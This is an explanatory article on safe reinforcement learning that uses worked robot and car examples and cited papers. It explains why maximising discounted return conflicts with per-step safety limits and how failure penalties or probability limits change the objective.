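# Long-run reward and step-by-step safety in reinforcement learning: why they conflict and how the objective can be changed

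## What reinforcement learning maximises and what a safety limit demands

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical score, the reward. Engineers have applied it to board games, robots, self-driving cars and power systems, and more recently to large language models. Because the total is what counts, a chess program may give up a piece, and a robot learning to walk may stumble, if that leads to a higher total over time. A safety limit on a physical machine, however, usually has to hold at every moment. A robot that works among people must never run into any of them, and a thousand smooth trips do not make up for one collision. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to build learning systems that earn a high total reward while staying within such limits.

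### One robot as a decision process

A wheeled robot that carries supplies along a hospital corridor might read its sensors and set its motors fifty times a second. The program that chooses the motor settings is the *agent*. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position and speed, its battery charge, where the nearby people are and how fast they are walking. An *action* is one setting of the motors. After each action, the robot enters a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The agent also receives a *reward*, such as one point for every step that brings the robot closer to its destination.

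States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the history. Whether this holds depends mostly on how the engineer describes the state. If the description leaves out speed, for example, the robot's position alone is not enough to predict where it will be a fiftieth of a second later.

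A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. It may be deterministic ("if a person is within two metres, slow down") or partly random, and learning means changing it. The agent normally starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to find out from experience what its actions do.

### The discounted return

The usual objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards weighted less:

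G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The value of a policy in a state is its average return starting from that state. In a process with finitely many states and actions, a single policy has the highest value in every state, and such a policy is called optimal.

Discounting has two mathematical justifications. The first is that without it, a robot that earns a point on every step forever and one that earns a point on every second step both have an infinite total, so the objective cannot rank them. The second is that discounting bounds the return, which never exceeds 1/(1−γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is below 1.

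The other reason concerns learning. An action is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. An algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses for all these values and repeatedly recompute each from the others by this rule, called the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of rounds needed is at most 1/(1−γ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to the acceptable error. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce an error of 100 points to one. At γ = 1, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink, so this argument for convergence fails.

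The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps beyond which rewards hardly affect the agent's choice. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or two seconds at fifty decisions a second. The cut-off is gradual, since a reward keeps half its weight after 69 steps and 37 per cent after 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For ε = 0.01 that is 459 steps, a little over nine seconds. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a delayed reward can overcome its discount if it is large enough. A loss of 1,000 points ten seconds away still weighs between six and seven points now, as much as six or seven steps of ordinary progress.

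γ may look like a technical setting, but it helps to decide which policy is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two small forked environments in which nothing else changes. In one, the best choice is the left branch for γ below 0.5 and the right branch above it. In the other it is left for very small γ, right for intermediate values, and left again for very large ones. So an engineer cannot count on a higher γ to push behaviour steadily in one direction, towards caution or anything else.

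Not every task goes on forever. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts decision problems by horizon into those that last a fixed number of steps, those that end when the agent reaches a terminal state, endless ones with discounting, and endless ones judged by average reward. A ten-minute trip by the hospital robot lasts 30,000 steps, 300 times the effective horizon. The agent can still plan after the first two seconds, because the optimal policy is optimal from every state. In the fifth minute, the agent weighs the next few seconds from the robot's current state, but it never weighs the trip as a whole.

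### Three meanings of "asymptotic"

Critics sometimes say that reinforcement learning promises good behaviour only "asymptotically". The word can refer to three separate things, and a criticism that is fair to one may not apply to the others.

It can describe the objective, which is a sum over an endless future. This has nothing to do with learning, because an agent with a perfect model of the corridor from the first step could have the same objective and act on it perfectly at once.

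It can also describe an algorithm that reaches the best policy only after unlimited data. Chen and colleagues report that the early theory of the core algorithms was of this kind: it let the number of samples go to infinity and held everything else fixed. Newer theory gives finite bounds. For Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects its estimate for one state and action each time the agent tries that pair, the main term of the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

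1 / (μ_min (1−γ)⁴ ε²)

where ε is the error one will accept and μ_min is the share of time that the agent spends on the pair it visits least. Suppose a crude model of the robot has 1,000 states and ten actions, all visited equally often. With γ = 0.99 and an error of one point, the formula gives 10¹² steps, or some 630 years of driving at fifty decisions a second. That is a worst case, and other algorithms do better, but "finite" is evidently no synonym for "soon".

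The assumptions behind the bound matter more for safety than the bound's size. The analysis requires that the agent keep visiting every state-action pair, including full throttle one metre from a wall. It also requires that the influence of the starting point fade over time, so that no event has a permanent effect. This is a strong form of *ergodicity*, which usually means that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that falls down a stairwell and cannot climb back to the corridor violates even the usual form. Wachi, Shen and Sui observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms depend on ergodicity but many practical applications lack it, since a machine often cannot recover by itself after a catastrophic action.

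The remaining sense concerns an agent that becomes optimal in whatever environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined this for a class of possible environments. In every environment in the class, the gap between the best return still attainable and the agent's expected return must shrink to zero over time. (A weaker version requires this only of the average gap over time.) Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same point in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

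### A limit on every step, and a limit on the run

Suppose a cost measures how close the robot comes to harm at each step, for instance its speed when a person is within reach. *Per-step safety* requires this cost to stay under its limit at every step, and a step over the limit is a *violation*. The limit may change from step to step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many of the constraints that matter most in practice have this form. In their example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Whether it may let go depends only on the current state, and one wrong release ends the task for good. The more common kind of constrained problem caps the expected total cost, which would let good steps make up for that release.

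*Run-level safety* is the requirement that a whole run of a stated length finish without failure, with at least a stated probability. If every step of a finite run is certain to be safe, so is the run. If each step carries some risk, the risk over the whole run can be much higher, so a per-step safety figure means little without the number of steps. Suppose each step of the ten-minute trip carries an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a collision. About 26 per cent of trips would then end in one. For 99 per cent of trips to finish without a collision, the chance per step must be no more than about one in three million.

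Either requirement must also specify when it starts to apply. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that produce a safe final policy from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe while the agent learns. If the robot learns only in an accurate simulator and its policy no longer changes once it enters the building, safety after training may be enough. If it learns in the corridor itself, the limit must hold throughout training as well.

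Safety during training is harder to achieve than safety only after convergence. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that are safe only after convergence learn efficiently because they put no hard restriction on what the agent may try. Methods that are safe during training either need a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment or start from a policy already known to be safe and extend it cautiously. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the field in much the same way: prior knowledge makes strict guarantees possible, while methods that learn the task and its limits together keep to the limits only on average.

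Researchers can differ on whether to class a method as safe during training or safe after convergence. RL-CBF, a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues, corrects a learning agent's actions using a partly known model of the machine. Wachi and colleagues credit it with safety during training. Zhao and colleagues list it among the methods that are safe after convergence, and stress that its guarantee relies on the known part of the model and on well-calibrated estimates of the rest. A guarantee of safety during training therefore depends on the knowledge the engineer supplies beforehand.

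### Not yet failed, but past saving

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. An agent that only checks at each step that it is staying out of this set can still end up in it. Massiani and colleagues explain that some states are not failures themselves, but every possible course of action from them ends in one.

For example, a car drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping distance is speed squared over twice the deceleration, so the car needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If it starts braking only 8 metres from the wall, it is a fifth of a second too late. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later, at roughly 4.5 m/s. The controller makes some 55 decisions in that time, and a test for contact with the wall detects none at any of them.

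The *viability kernel*, or maximal safe set, is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For this car, if we ignore steering, it contains the states in which the distance to the wall in metres is at least one tenth of the square of the speed in metres per second. A controller that keeps the car in this set can always brake in time. In practice it also needs some margin, because at fifty decisions a second the car travels 20 centimetres between decisions.

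Viability guarantees only that a system can still avoid failure. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states, numbered 1 to 5, where state 5 is a crash. In state 4, the ship is like the car at 8 metres, still intact but certain to crash whatever it does. State 3 is viable, but the ship can never return from it to states 1 or 2. The hospital robot could likewise be safe but stuck in a corner with a flat battery.

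Researchers define the kernel in several ways, and the boundary depends on the definition. Massiani and colleagues define it for a deterministic system. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires the policy to avoid failure with probability one, and Rao and colleagues require it to avoid failure whatever disturbance an adversary chooses. If the road may turn wet and stay wet, so that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², both requirements put the boundary for the car at about 17 metres instead of 10. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite number of steps, which is easier to estimate from data. Those steps must cover enough time to include the failure. With a look-ahead of one second, the car at 8 metres would wrongly count as viable, because the crash is 1.1 seconds away.

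This delay grows with speed. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 metres to stop. If it is 90 metres from the wall and drives on without braking, it hits the wall three seconds later. That is 150 steps, after which a reward at γ = 0.99 has 22 per cent of its full weight. A faster machine has to act earlier to prevent damage, so the discount reduces the weight of that damage more at the last moment when the agent can still prevent it.

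Guarantees about the return fall short of a safety limit in two ways. First, the return adds up rewards, so gains at some steps can offset a loss at another, whereas the limit depends on the worst step of the run. Second, the classical results describe the end of learning, but a robot among people needs its limit to hold from the first step. A method can fix either problem without fixing the other. Rao and colleagues' method aims at safety at every step, but their theory guarantees it only for the policy that learning finally settles on. DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that Wachi and colleagues list as safe both during and after training, limits only the expected total of a cost.

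## How a reward-maximising robot comes to accept failure

Suppose a walking robot has two gaits. With the careful gait, it earns 1 point per step and never falls. With the fast gait, it covers more ground and earns 1.1 points per step, but each step carries a chance q = 0.001 of a fall, after which it earns nothing. A step is again one decision. At fifty decisions a second, a robot using the fast gait falls after 1,000 steps on average, or twenty seconds.

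At γ = 0.99 the careful gait is worth 1/(1−γ) = 100 points. With the fast gait the robot earns 1.1 points now and, with probability 1−q, stands in the same position one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies

V = 1.1 + γ(1−q)V

which gives V = 1.1/(1−γ(1−q)) = 1.1/0.01099, or about 100.09. The fast gait is ahead by less than a tenth of a point, and an agent that maximises the return will choose it. The robot then gets through 1,000 steps without a fall in only 37 per cent of runs (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

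More training would not change this, because the robot in the example already knows q exactly. A fast step earns an extra 0.1 points but carries a 0.001 chance of a fall, which would lose the robot its future reward. That future reward is worth 99 points after one step of discounting, so the risk lowers the expected total by 0.099 points, slightly less than the fast step earns. The reward does not otherwise penalise a fall, even if the robot breaks a leg or a person is standing in the way. A penalty of just over one point per fall would be enough to make the robot choose the slower step.

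Engineers who train legged robots calculate reward in much the same way. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training in simulation with a critic, a network that predicts the infinite discounted sum of future rewards. If a run reaches its time limit, the algorithm adds the reward the robot could still have expected. The sum stops when the robot falls, so the robot loses only its future reward unless the designer adds a penalty.

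### Raising the discount factor

The two gaits are worth the same when

q = 0.1(1−γ)/γ

and the agent prefers the fast one whenever the risk is below that. The 0.1 is the fast gait's bonus, so the tolerated risk per step is roughly the bonus divided by the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.00101, just above the robot's actual risk. At γ = 0.999 it is about 0.0001, and the choice reverses: the careful gait is worth 1,000 points and the fast one about 550.

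With q = 0.001, the switch happens at γ = 100/101, or about 0.9901. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite decision problem has such a threshold. Above it, the policies that maximise the discounted sum are the ones that remain best as γ approaches 1, and they also maximise the long-run average reward.

Raising γ is not a reliable solution, because the threshold depends on q, which a learning agent does not know in advance. If the fast gait's risk is only 0.0001 per step, that gait has the higher value again at γ = 0.999 (1,000.09 against 1,000), and the robot falls within 10,000 steps in 63 per cent of runs. The higher γ has not made the agent averse to falling. It still accepts a nearly 10 per cent chance of falling over one effective horizon, which is now ten times longer.

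In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether an engineer who knows the states and actions, but not the transition probabilities, can write a discounted reward whose best policies are always among those most likely to reach a goal. They proved that in general no such reward exists, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Whatever reward and γ the engineer picks, some transition probabilities delay the decisive event so long that it hardly affects the discounted sum. The proof adapts easily to the goal of never entering a bad state.

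The theorem rules out an exact translation that works for all probabilities, but not an approximate one. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that, as γ tends to 1, maximising a suitable discounted reward comes arbitrarily close to maximising the probability of staying safe, even when the agent cannot observe the full state. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem.

A γ near 1 also makes learning harder. The worst-case bound on the data that Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 10,000 for the same error. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the same increase with four standard algorithms on simulated robots. On a humanoid that restarts after each fall, the algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage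 over random behaviour. On a swimming robot, however, two of the four did about eight times as well by this measure. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, also found that the swimmer needed 0.999, while 0.99 worked better on the other five robots they tried. An engineer who raises γ to make a robot safer may therefore get a worse policy overall.

### When the robot can get up again

The average-reward criterion drops the discount and ranks policies by their long-run reward per step. If a fall is permanent, the fast gait's average is zero, because the robot walks for a while and then lies still forever. The careful gait averages 1, so it ranks higher.

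The careful gait comes out ahead only if it is perfectly safe. Any gait with a constant risk of a permanent fall, however small, also averages zero in the long run, so a robot that typically lasts twenty seconds scores the same as one that typically lasts a century. Hisaki and Ono met the same problem with simulated walking robots. They restarted the robot after each fall and applied a penalty for the restart, which made the loss from a fall temporary.

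Suppose someone puts the fallen robot back to work after 10 steps. With the fast gait, it walks 1,000 steps on average before falling, earns 1,100 points, and then loses 10 steps to the fall. Its long-run average is 1,100/1,010, or about 1.09 points per step, so the fast gait again earns more than the alternative, even without discounting.

| | Careful gait | Fast gait, permanent fall | Fast gait, back after 10 steps |
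|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 100 | 100.09 | 109 |
| Value at γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,089 |
| Long-run average per step | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |

In the last column, the fast gait earns more reward at every γ. A fall now loses the robot at most ten steps of ordinary reward, or 10 points, so a 0.001 chance of falling lowers the expected reward by at most 0.01, a tenth of the bonus. The fast gait is the right choice if a fall only wastes time, but the wrong one if the robot lands on somebody, because the reward includes only the lost time.

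The fast gait earns a higher average reward than the careful one as long as recovery takes fewer than 100 steps, or two seconds. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) reports that the recovery motions supplied by a robot's manufacturer take more than ten seconds. If recovery takes 500 steps, or ten seconds, the fast gait averages 0.73, which is less than the careful gait earns. The paper also describes training a policy that quickly rolls and jumps upright. If such a policy brought recovery below two seconds, an agent that maximised average reward would return to the fast gait, even though it falls.

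Wan and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off in simulation. They trained the same algorithms under two rules. Under the first, the agent counted rewards only up to a fall, while under the second, the robot restarted at once with a 10-point penalty and later rewards counted too. With the algorithm SAC, the humanoid trained under the second rule earned 8.01 points per step and restarted 163.5 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 6.16 points and 1.4 restarts under the first. Most other combinations of robot and algorithm showed the same pattern. They present this as an advantage because a robot that may fall can pursue rewards it would otherwise have to give up.

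However, not all of those falls gained enough reward to justify their penalty. In a follow-up with SAC, the humanoid restarted 215 times when the penalty for a restart was 1 point and 2.2 times when it was 100, but its reward before penalties was almost the same (7.64 and 7.61 points per step). Almost all the falls under the smaller penalty therefore gained nothing. The agent had little to gain from avoiding them, and learning did not eliminate them. A real learning algorithm may therefore fall more often than the ideal agent in the two-gait example, which falls only when doing so increases its total reward.

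Alur and colleagues show that an undiscounted average needs memory to protect against a first fall. Their second theorem uses a reward machine, which is a reward rule with an internal state. It gives 1 point per step until the first failure and 0 from then on, even if the robot gets up and walks away. The long-run average then equals the probability of never failing. For the fast gait, this probability is zero, whatever the recovery time. However, this reward does not distinguish one fall from a hundred and does not account for speed, so the engineer must still decide how to combine it with the task.

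### Delay, averaging and compounding

The fast gait owes its appeal to more than one cause, and the remedies differ.

*Delay* makes a loss count for less because the objective discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066. Raising γ reduces this effect.

*Averaging over runs* can lead a robot to accept falls even without a discount. In a run of exactly 100 steps, with every step weighted equally and any fall permanent, the careful gait earns 100 points. The fast gait ends in a fall in 9.5 per cent of runs but still earns 104.7 points on average, because the extra points in the good runs outweigh the points lost in the bad ones. Without a discount, the fast gait stays ahead on average for runs of up to about 194 steps.

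Small risks *compound* under any objective. For 99 per cent of 1,000-step runs to finish without a fall, the risk per step must be no more than about 0.00001. The fast gait's risk is a hundred times that, though 0.001 looks small on its own. Falls this rare are also hard to learn about. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.00001, one must watch the robot take about 300,000 steps without a fall, which is an hour and forty minutes of walking.

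An engineer could try to meet the 99 per cent target by adjusting γ alone. Under the switching rule, the effective horizon must be about 10,000 steps, ten times the length of the run, so γ must be about 0.9999. If the fast gait's bonus were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the horizon would have to be 50,000 steps. The safety limit would therefore depend on the size of the speed bonus, and every change to the reward would require a new γ.

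### Computing the chance of failure without a discount

A more direct approach is to estimate the chance of failure separately from the reward. This estimate can also be discounted, because algorithms for estimating long-run quantities usually rely on a discount. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a network to predict a discounted failure value, which gives the first violation less weight the later it comes. They prove that a low value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is far off. At γ = 0.99 the fast gait scores about 0.09, although the robot is certain to fall eventually. A gait with a 9 per cent chance of falling on the first step and no risk afterwards would score the same.

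Simsir and colleagues discount future costs on purpose so that the agent reacts more strongly to violations that are close. They also keep an undiscounted count of the costs in each run and raise the safety penalty when the count exceeds a budget. The discounted value is a reasonable warning signal, but it should not be interpreted as the probability of failure over a whole run.

A discounted safety value equals the chance of staying safe over a run in one case, when the run ends after each step with probability 1−γ, as Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) show in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. At γ = 0.99 such runs last 99 steps on average, and the fast gait's safety value is 0.91. This value is accurate if the robot's jobs end at random in this way, but it is misleading for a trip of known length, even when the average length is right. At γ = 0.999 the random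 run averages 999 steps and the fast gait scores 0.50, because many of those runs are short. Over a fixed 1,000 steps, the robot stays upright only 37 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues introduce the discount because repeated updates need not converge without it, which is also the reason for discounting the return. With the careful gait, for example, the robot is in the same state at this step and the next, so its chance of staying safe forever from this step equals its chance from the next. Any number satisfies that equation. An algorithm that starts from a guess of 0.3 will stay at 0.3, though the true answer is 1. With the discount, 1 is the only solution.

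In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) argue that, for safety, "the calculation of probability cannot be discounted", even if the reward is. They want a fixed rule that, in every state, picks the most rewarding action among those whose chance of leading to failure is within a threshold. If no action qualifies, the rule should pick the least dangerous one. When a fall is permanent, the chance of eventually falling is 0 with the careful gait and 1 with the fast one, so any threshold below 1 excludes the fast gait whatever the discount factor γ.

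Learning such a rule can go wrong, as Lee and colleagues found in an example with a single decision. An agent stands between a failure state on its left and a goal some way to its right. Each move costs a point, so failing early is cheap. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise, and the threshold on failure is 0.85, deliberately lax. The learning then runs as follows:

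1. The current policy is to go right, with a failure probability of 0.59. The agent considers going left once and right ever after, and estimates a failure probability of 0.82. That is within the threshold and pays better, so the policy becomes "left".
2. The agent now goes left every time it returns to the same spot, and the failure probability is 0.89. That is over the threshold, so the policy goes back to "right".
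3. Under "right", the estimate for going left is 0.82 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

The estimate in the first step is correct for a single departure from the policy, but not for what happens once that departure becomes the policy. Lee and colleagues attribute this error to using a fixed, non-random rule and also requiring it to be best in every state. They then tested naive learning on a small grid beside a cliff. For thresholds around 0.8, the algorithm rated its policy as safe when it was not.

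Their remedy starts from the chance of failure within one step, which depends only on the action, not on the rest of the policy. The algorithm then extends the look-ahead one step at a time, and an action that exceeds the threshold at a shorter look-ahead remains forbidden at every longer one. On the grid, with a look-ahead of 15 steps, the oscillation and the violations disappeared. The method needs a model of the environment and is conservative. The look-ahead also has to be long enough to capture the danger. Over 15 steps the fast gait falls only 1.5 per cent of the time, so it would pass a 5 per cent threshold.

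With a limit on the whole run, what the robot may do now also depends on what it has already done. A 1 per cent limit on a run of 1,000 steps allows at most ten fast steps. The robot may therefore speed up at step 900 only if it has taken fewer than ten, but its present state does not include that count. If it plans afresh at step 900 with a new 1 per cent limit, it allows itself ten more fast steps.

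Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, discuss a counterexample of this kind, due to Moshe Haviv. The limit on failure is 12.5 per cent. Half of all runs go down a branch with a 20 per cent risk that the agent cannot control. The other half reach a choice between an action with a 5 per cent risk and one with a 10 per cent risk but a higher reward. An agent that plans from the start must choose the safer action, because the riskier one brings the total risk to 15 per cent. An agent that plans from the moment of choice may take the riskier one, because 10 per cent is within the limit. The best continuation therefore depends on where the planning began. This violates the principle behind the Bellman equation, that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached.

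Misra and colleagues resolve the conflict by counting only the risk that lies ahead from the present state, so their method picks the higher-reward action. They argue that once a run has avoided the dangerous branch, the risk of that branch no longer matters. This makes the policy consistent, but by their own figures 15 per cent of runs from the start end in failure, which is more than the limit allowed. An engineer who wants the limit to hold for the whole run has to let the agent keep track of the risk it has already taken, or forbid the higher-reward action.

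## The case for penalising failure in the reward

The simplest remedy keeps the classical objective and subtracts a fixed *penalty* from the reward when the agent fails. The agent still maximises one discounted sum, so any standard algorithm can train it, and the engineer needs neither a model of the robot nor a second program to check its actions. An obvious objection is that the agent will still accept failure if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

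Massiani and colleagues proved that in one important class of problems, a large enough penalty for failure works as a strict limit. In these problems, the outcome of every action is certain, and an agent that has left the viability kernel cannot put off failure indefinitely. With some finite penalty, every optimal policy then avoids failure from any starting state in the kernel and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Both results also hold for any larger penalty.

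### How large the penalty must be

The threshold depends on T_f, the longest time an agent outside the kernel can delay failure. For example, the braking car needs two seconds to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s. If it brakes a few centimetres too late, it touches the wall near the end of those two seconds. At fifty decisions a second, T_f is therefore about 100 steps.

In slightly simplified notation, any penalty above the following value is enough:

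p* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T_f+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] · γ^(−T_f)

- R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. Multiplied by the fraction beside it, it gives the most the agent can collect before it fails.
- R_leave is the highest reward for an action that ends outside the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest for an action that ends inside it. The difference is the most the agent can gain by stepping out.
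- V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel, which is the least the agent can count on if it stays.
- γ^(−T_f) cancels the discount on the penalty, which may arrive T_f steps after the fatal action.

The proof compares the highest return an agent can get by leaving the kernel with the lowest it can get by staying inside. An agent outside can collect at most R_out per step until it fails, when it receives the penalty p, weighted by at least γ^(T_f). Raising p therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit. It cannot do the same to states inside, because from there the agent can always follow a safe policy and avoid the penalty. Above p*, leaving is always worth less than staying, so an optimal policy never leaves. Since safe policies never incur the penalty, their penalised returns equal their ordinary returns. The optimal policy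 is therefore also the best of the safe policies, and a larger penalty does no harm.

With T_f = 100, the factor γ^(−T_f) is about 2.7 at γ = 0.99 but about 37,600 at γ = 0.9. The table applies the formula to the car, assuming the worst case for every reward term.

| γ | γ^(−100) | Threshold, rewards from 0 to 1 | Threshold, rewards from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37,600 | 418,000 | 837,000 |
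| 0.99 | 2.7 | 177 | 453 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 107 | 1,214 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent looks about ten steps ahead and the crash may be a hundred steps away, so only a huge penalty can influence the decision that causes it. But a higher γ can also raise the threshold, which nearly triples between 0.99 and 0.999 in the last column. If the agent can lose a point per step while driving safely, then at γ = 0.999 it expects to lose up to 1,000 points by staying safe, and a crash would end those losses.

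The formula usually overestimates the penalty an engineer needs. It is exact in one example from Massiani and colleagues, where a robot on a shelf loses one point per unit of time while it stays up and gains one point per unit while it falls. With their settings, the smallest sufficient penalty is about 4.4 points if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar result for a penalty applied at every step after failure instead of once. For rewards from 0 to 1, failure within 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the required penalty by the same reasoning is just over 1.73 points per step. If it continues forever, its discounted total at the moment of failure is about 173 points, close to the 177 in the table.

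The limit on the time to failure excludes many smooth mathematical models, in which a system just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. T_f is then infinite and the formula gives no threshold. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic at the boundary. They cite a model of a landing honeybee that slows down as it approaches and in theory never arrives, whereas real bees land because they stretch out their legs.

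### Rewards that need less of a penalty

How much penalty a task needs depends heavily on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6 and one decision per second. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough, because it could earn no reward on the way to a failure.

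Engineers often add rewards to guide learning, and these can make failure more attractive. The satellite needed a failure penalty of 111 points when it was rewarded for being near the right distance at any speed, because it could collect reward while speeding past the target. It needed 136 when the reward instead penalised high speed and thruster use. Massiani and colleagues conclude that extra rewards are harmless if positive ones are given only inside the kernel and negative ones only outside it, but engineers seldom know exactly where the kernel's boundary is.

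The engineer can also end the car's run and apply the penalty as soon as the car can no longer stop in time. T_f is then zero, and with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of just over two points is enough, instead of 177. A one-line formula gives the car's stopping distance, but for a walking robot, finding the states from which it can no longer avoid failure may be the hardest part of the problem.

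### When failure is a matter of chance

The theorem does not cover the robot with two gaits, because a fast step sometimes ends in a fall and sometimes does not. At γ = 0.99, a fall costs the robot 99 points of future reward plus the penalty p. With a risk of q per step, it chooses the careful gait only if q(99 + p) exceeds the speed bonus of 0.1, that is, if

p > 0.1/q − 99

The threshold penalty is 1 point for a risk of 0.001 per step, 901 points for 0.0001, and 9,901 points for 0.00001. Because it grows without bound as the risk q shrinks, no single penalty is sufficient for every risk, although a sufficient one exists for any known risk.

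This may be acceptable if the engineer can say how much risk is tolerable. With a penalty of 9,901 points, the robot uses the fast gait only if its risk of falling is below one in 100,000 per step, so at least 99 per cent of 1,000-step runs finish without a fall. If the speed bonus were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same penalty would allow more risk, and the engineer would need 49,901 points for the same protection. The penalty must also be larger if the robot can return to work after a fall. If someone puts it back to work after 10 steps, it loses only about 9.5 points of future reward, and at q = 0.001 the penalty threshold rises from one point to about 90.

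A larger penalty can now also do harm. Suppose the careful gait carries a risk of one in 100,000 per step, and the robot can also stand still, which earns nothing and is safe. The robot walks carefully if the penalty is between about 2 and 100,000 points, and stands still if it is higher. Standing still is the best policy with no risk, as the theorem guarantees, but it is useless for a robot that has to deliver something. If even standing still carried some risk, no policy would be safe in the theorem's sense. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then make the optimal policy worse, and they recommend a limit on the probability of failure for such systems.

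*ROSARL* (2023) allows for chance by using a weaker definition of safety, under which a policy is safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability is not zero. In tasks that end, a finite penalty can produce such a policy, but the penalty needed depends on the size of the problem. If it is too small, an agent that loses reward while stuck in one state may enter an unsafe state to get out.

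### When some risk is allowed

Often the requirement is that failure be rare. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample showing that their method does not extend to this case. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or, with probability θ, take a risky action that earns one point and then ends in failure. The discount factor is γ = 0.1, and the discounted risk, 0.1θ, must not exceed 0.01. The best permitted policy therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

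In their calculation, the one-point reward for the risky action has a weight of 0.1, and the penalty, which comes a step later, has a weight of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the gain and loss are both 0.1 and cancel out. The agent then scores zero whether it never takes the risky action, takes it one time in ten or always takes it. At a penalty of 9 it always takes the action, and at 11 it never does. No penalty makes the policy the engineer wants the only optimal one, and at 10 a learning algorithm could settle on a policy that is certain to fail, because that policy is also optimal.

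The same thing happens with the two gaits when a limit on the whole run allows ten fast steps. The robot takes no fast steps if a fixed penalty is above one point, and takes every step fast if the penalty is below one point.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against fixed penalties in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Their simplest example has one variable, an angle x between 0° and 90°. The task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. A fixed penalty replaces the limit with a weight c, and the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. No value of c gives 30°. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where cos x is largest.

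Fixed weights fail here because the problem is not convex, and compromises between the two extremes score worse than the extremes. An agent can achieve a compromise on average by choosing at random between a bold policy and a cautious one, but a fixed penalty does not determine how often it should choose each, as the tie at a penalty of 10 shows. If the limit on sin x is 0, however, every weight above 1 gives the right answer. Fixed penalties work best when failure must never happen, which is the case Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers.

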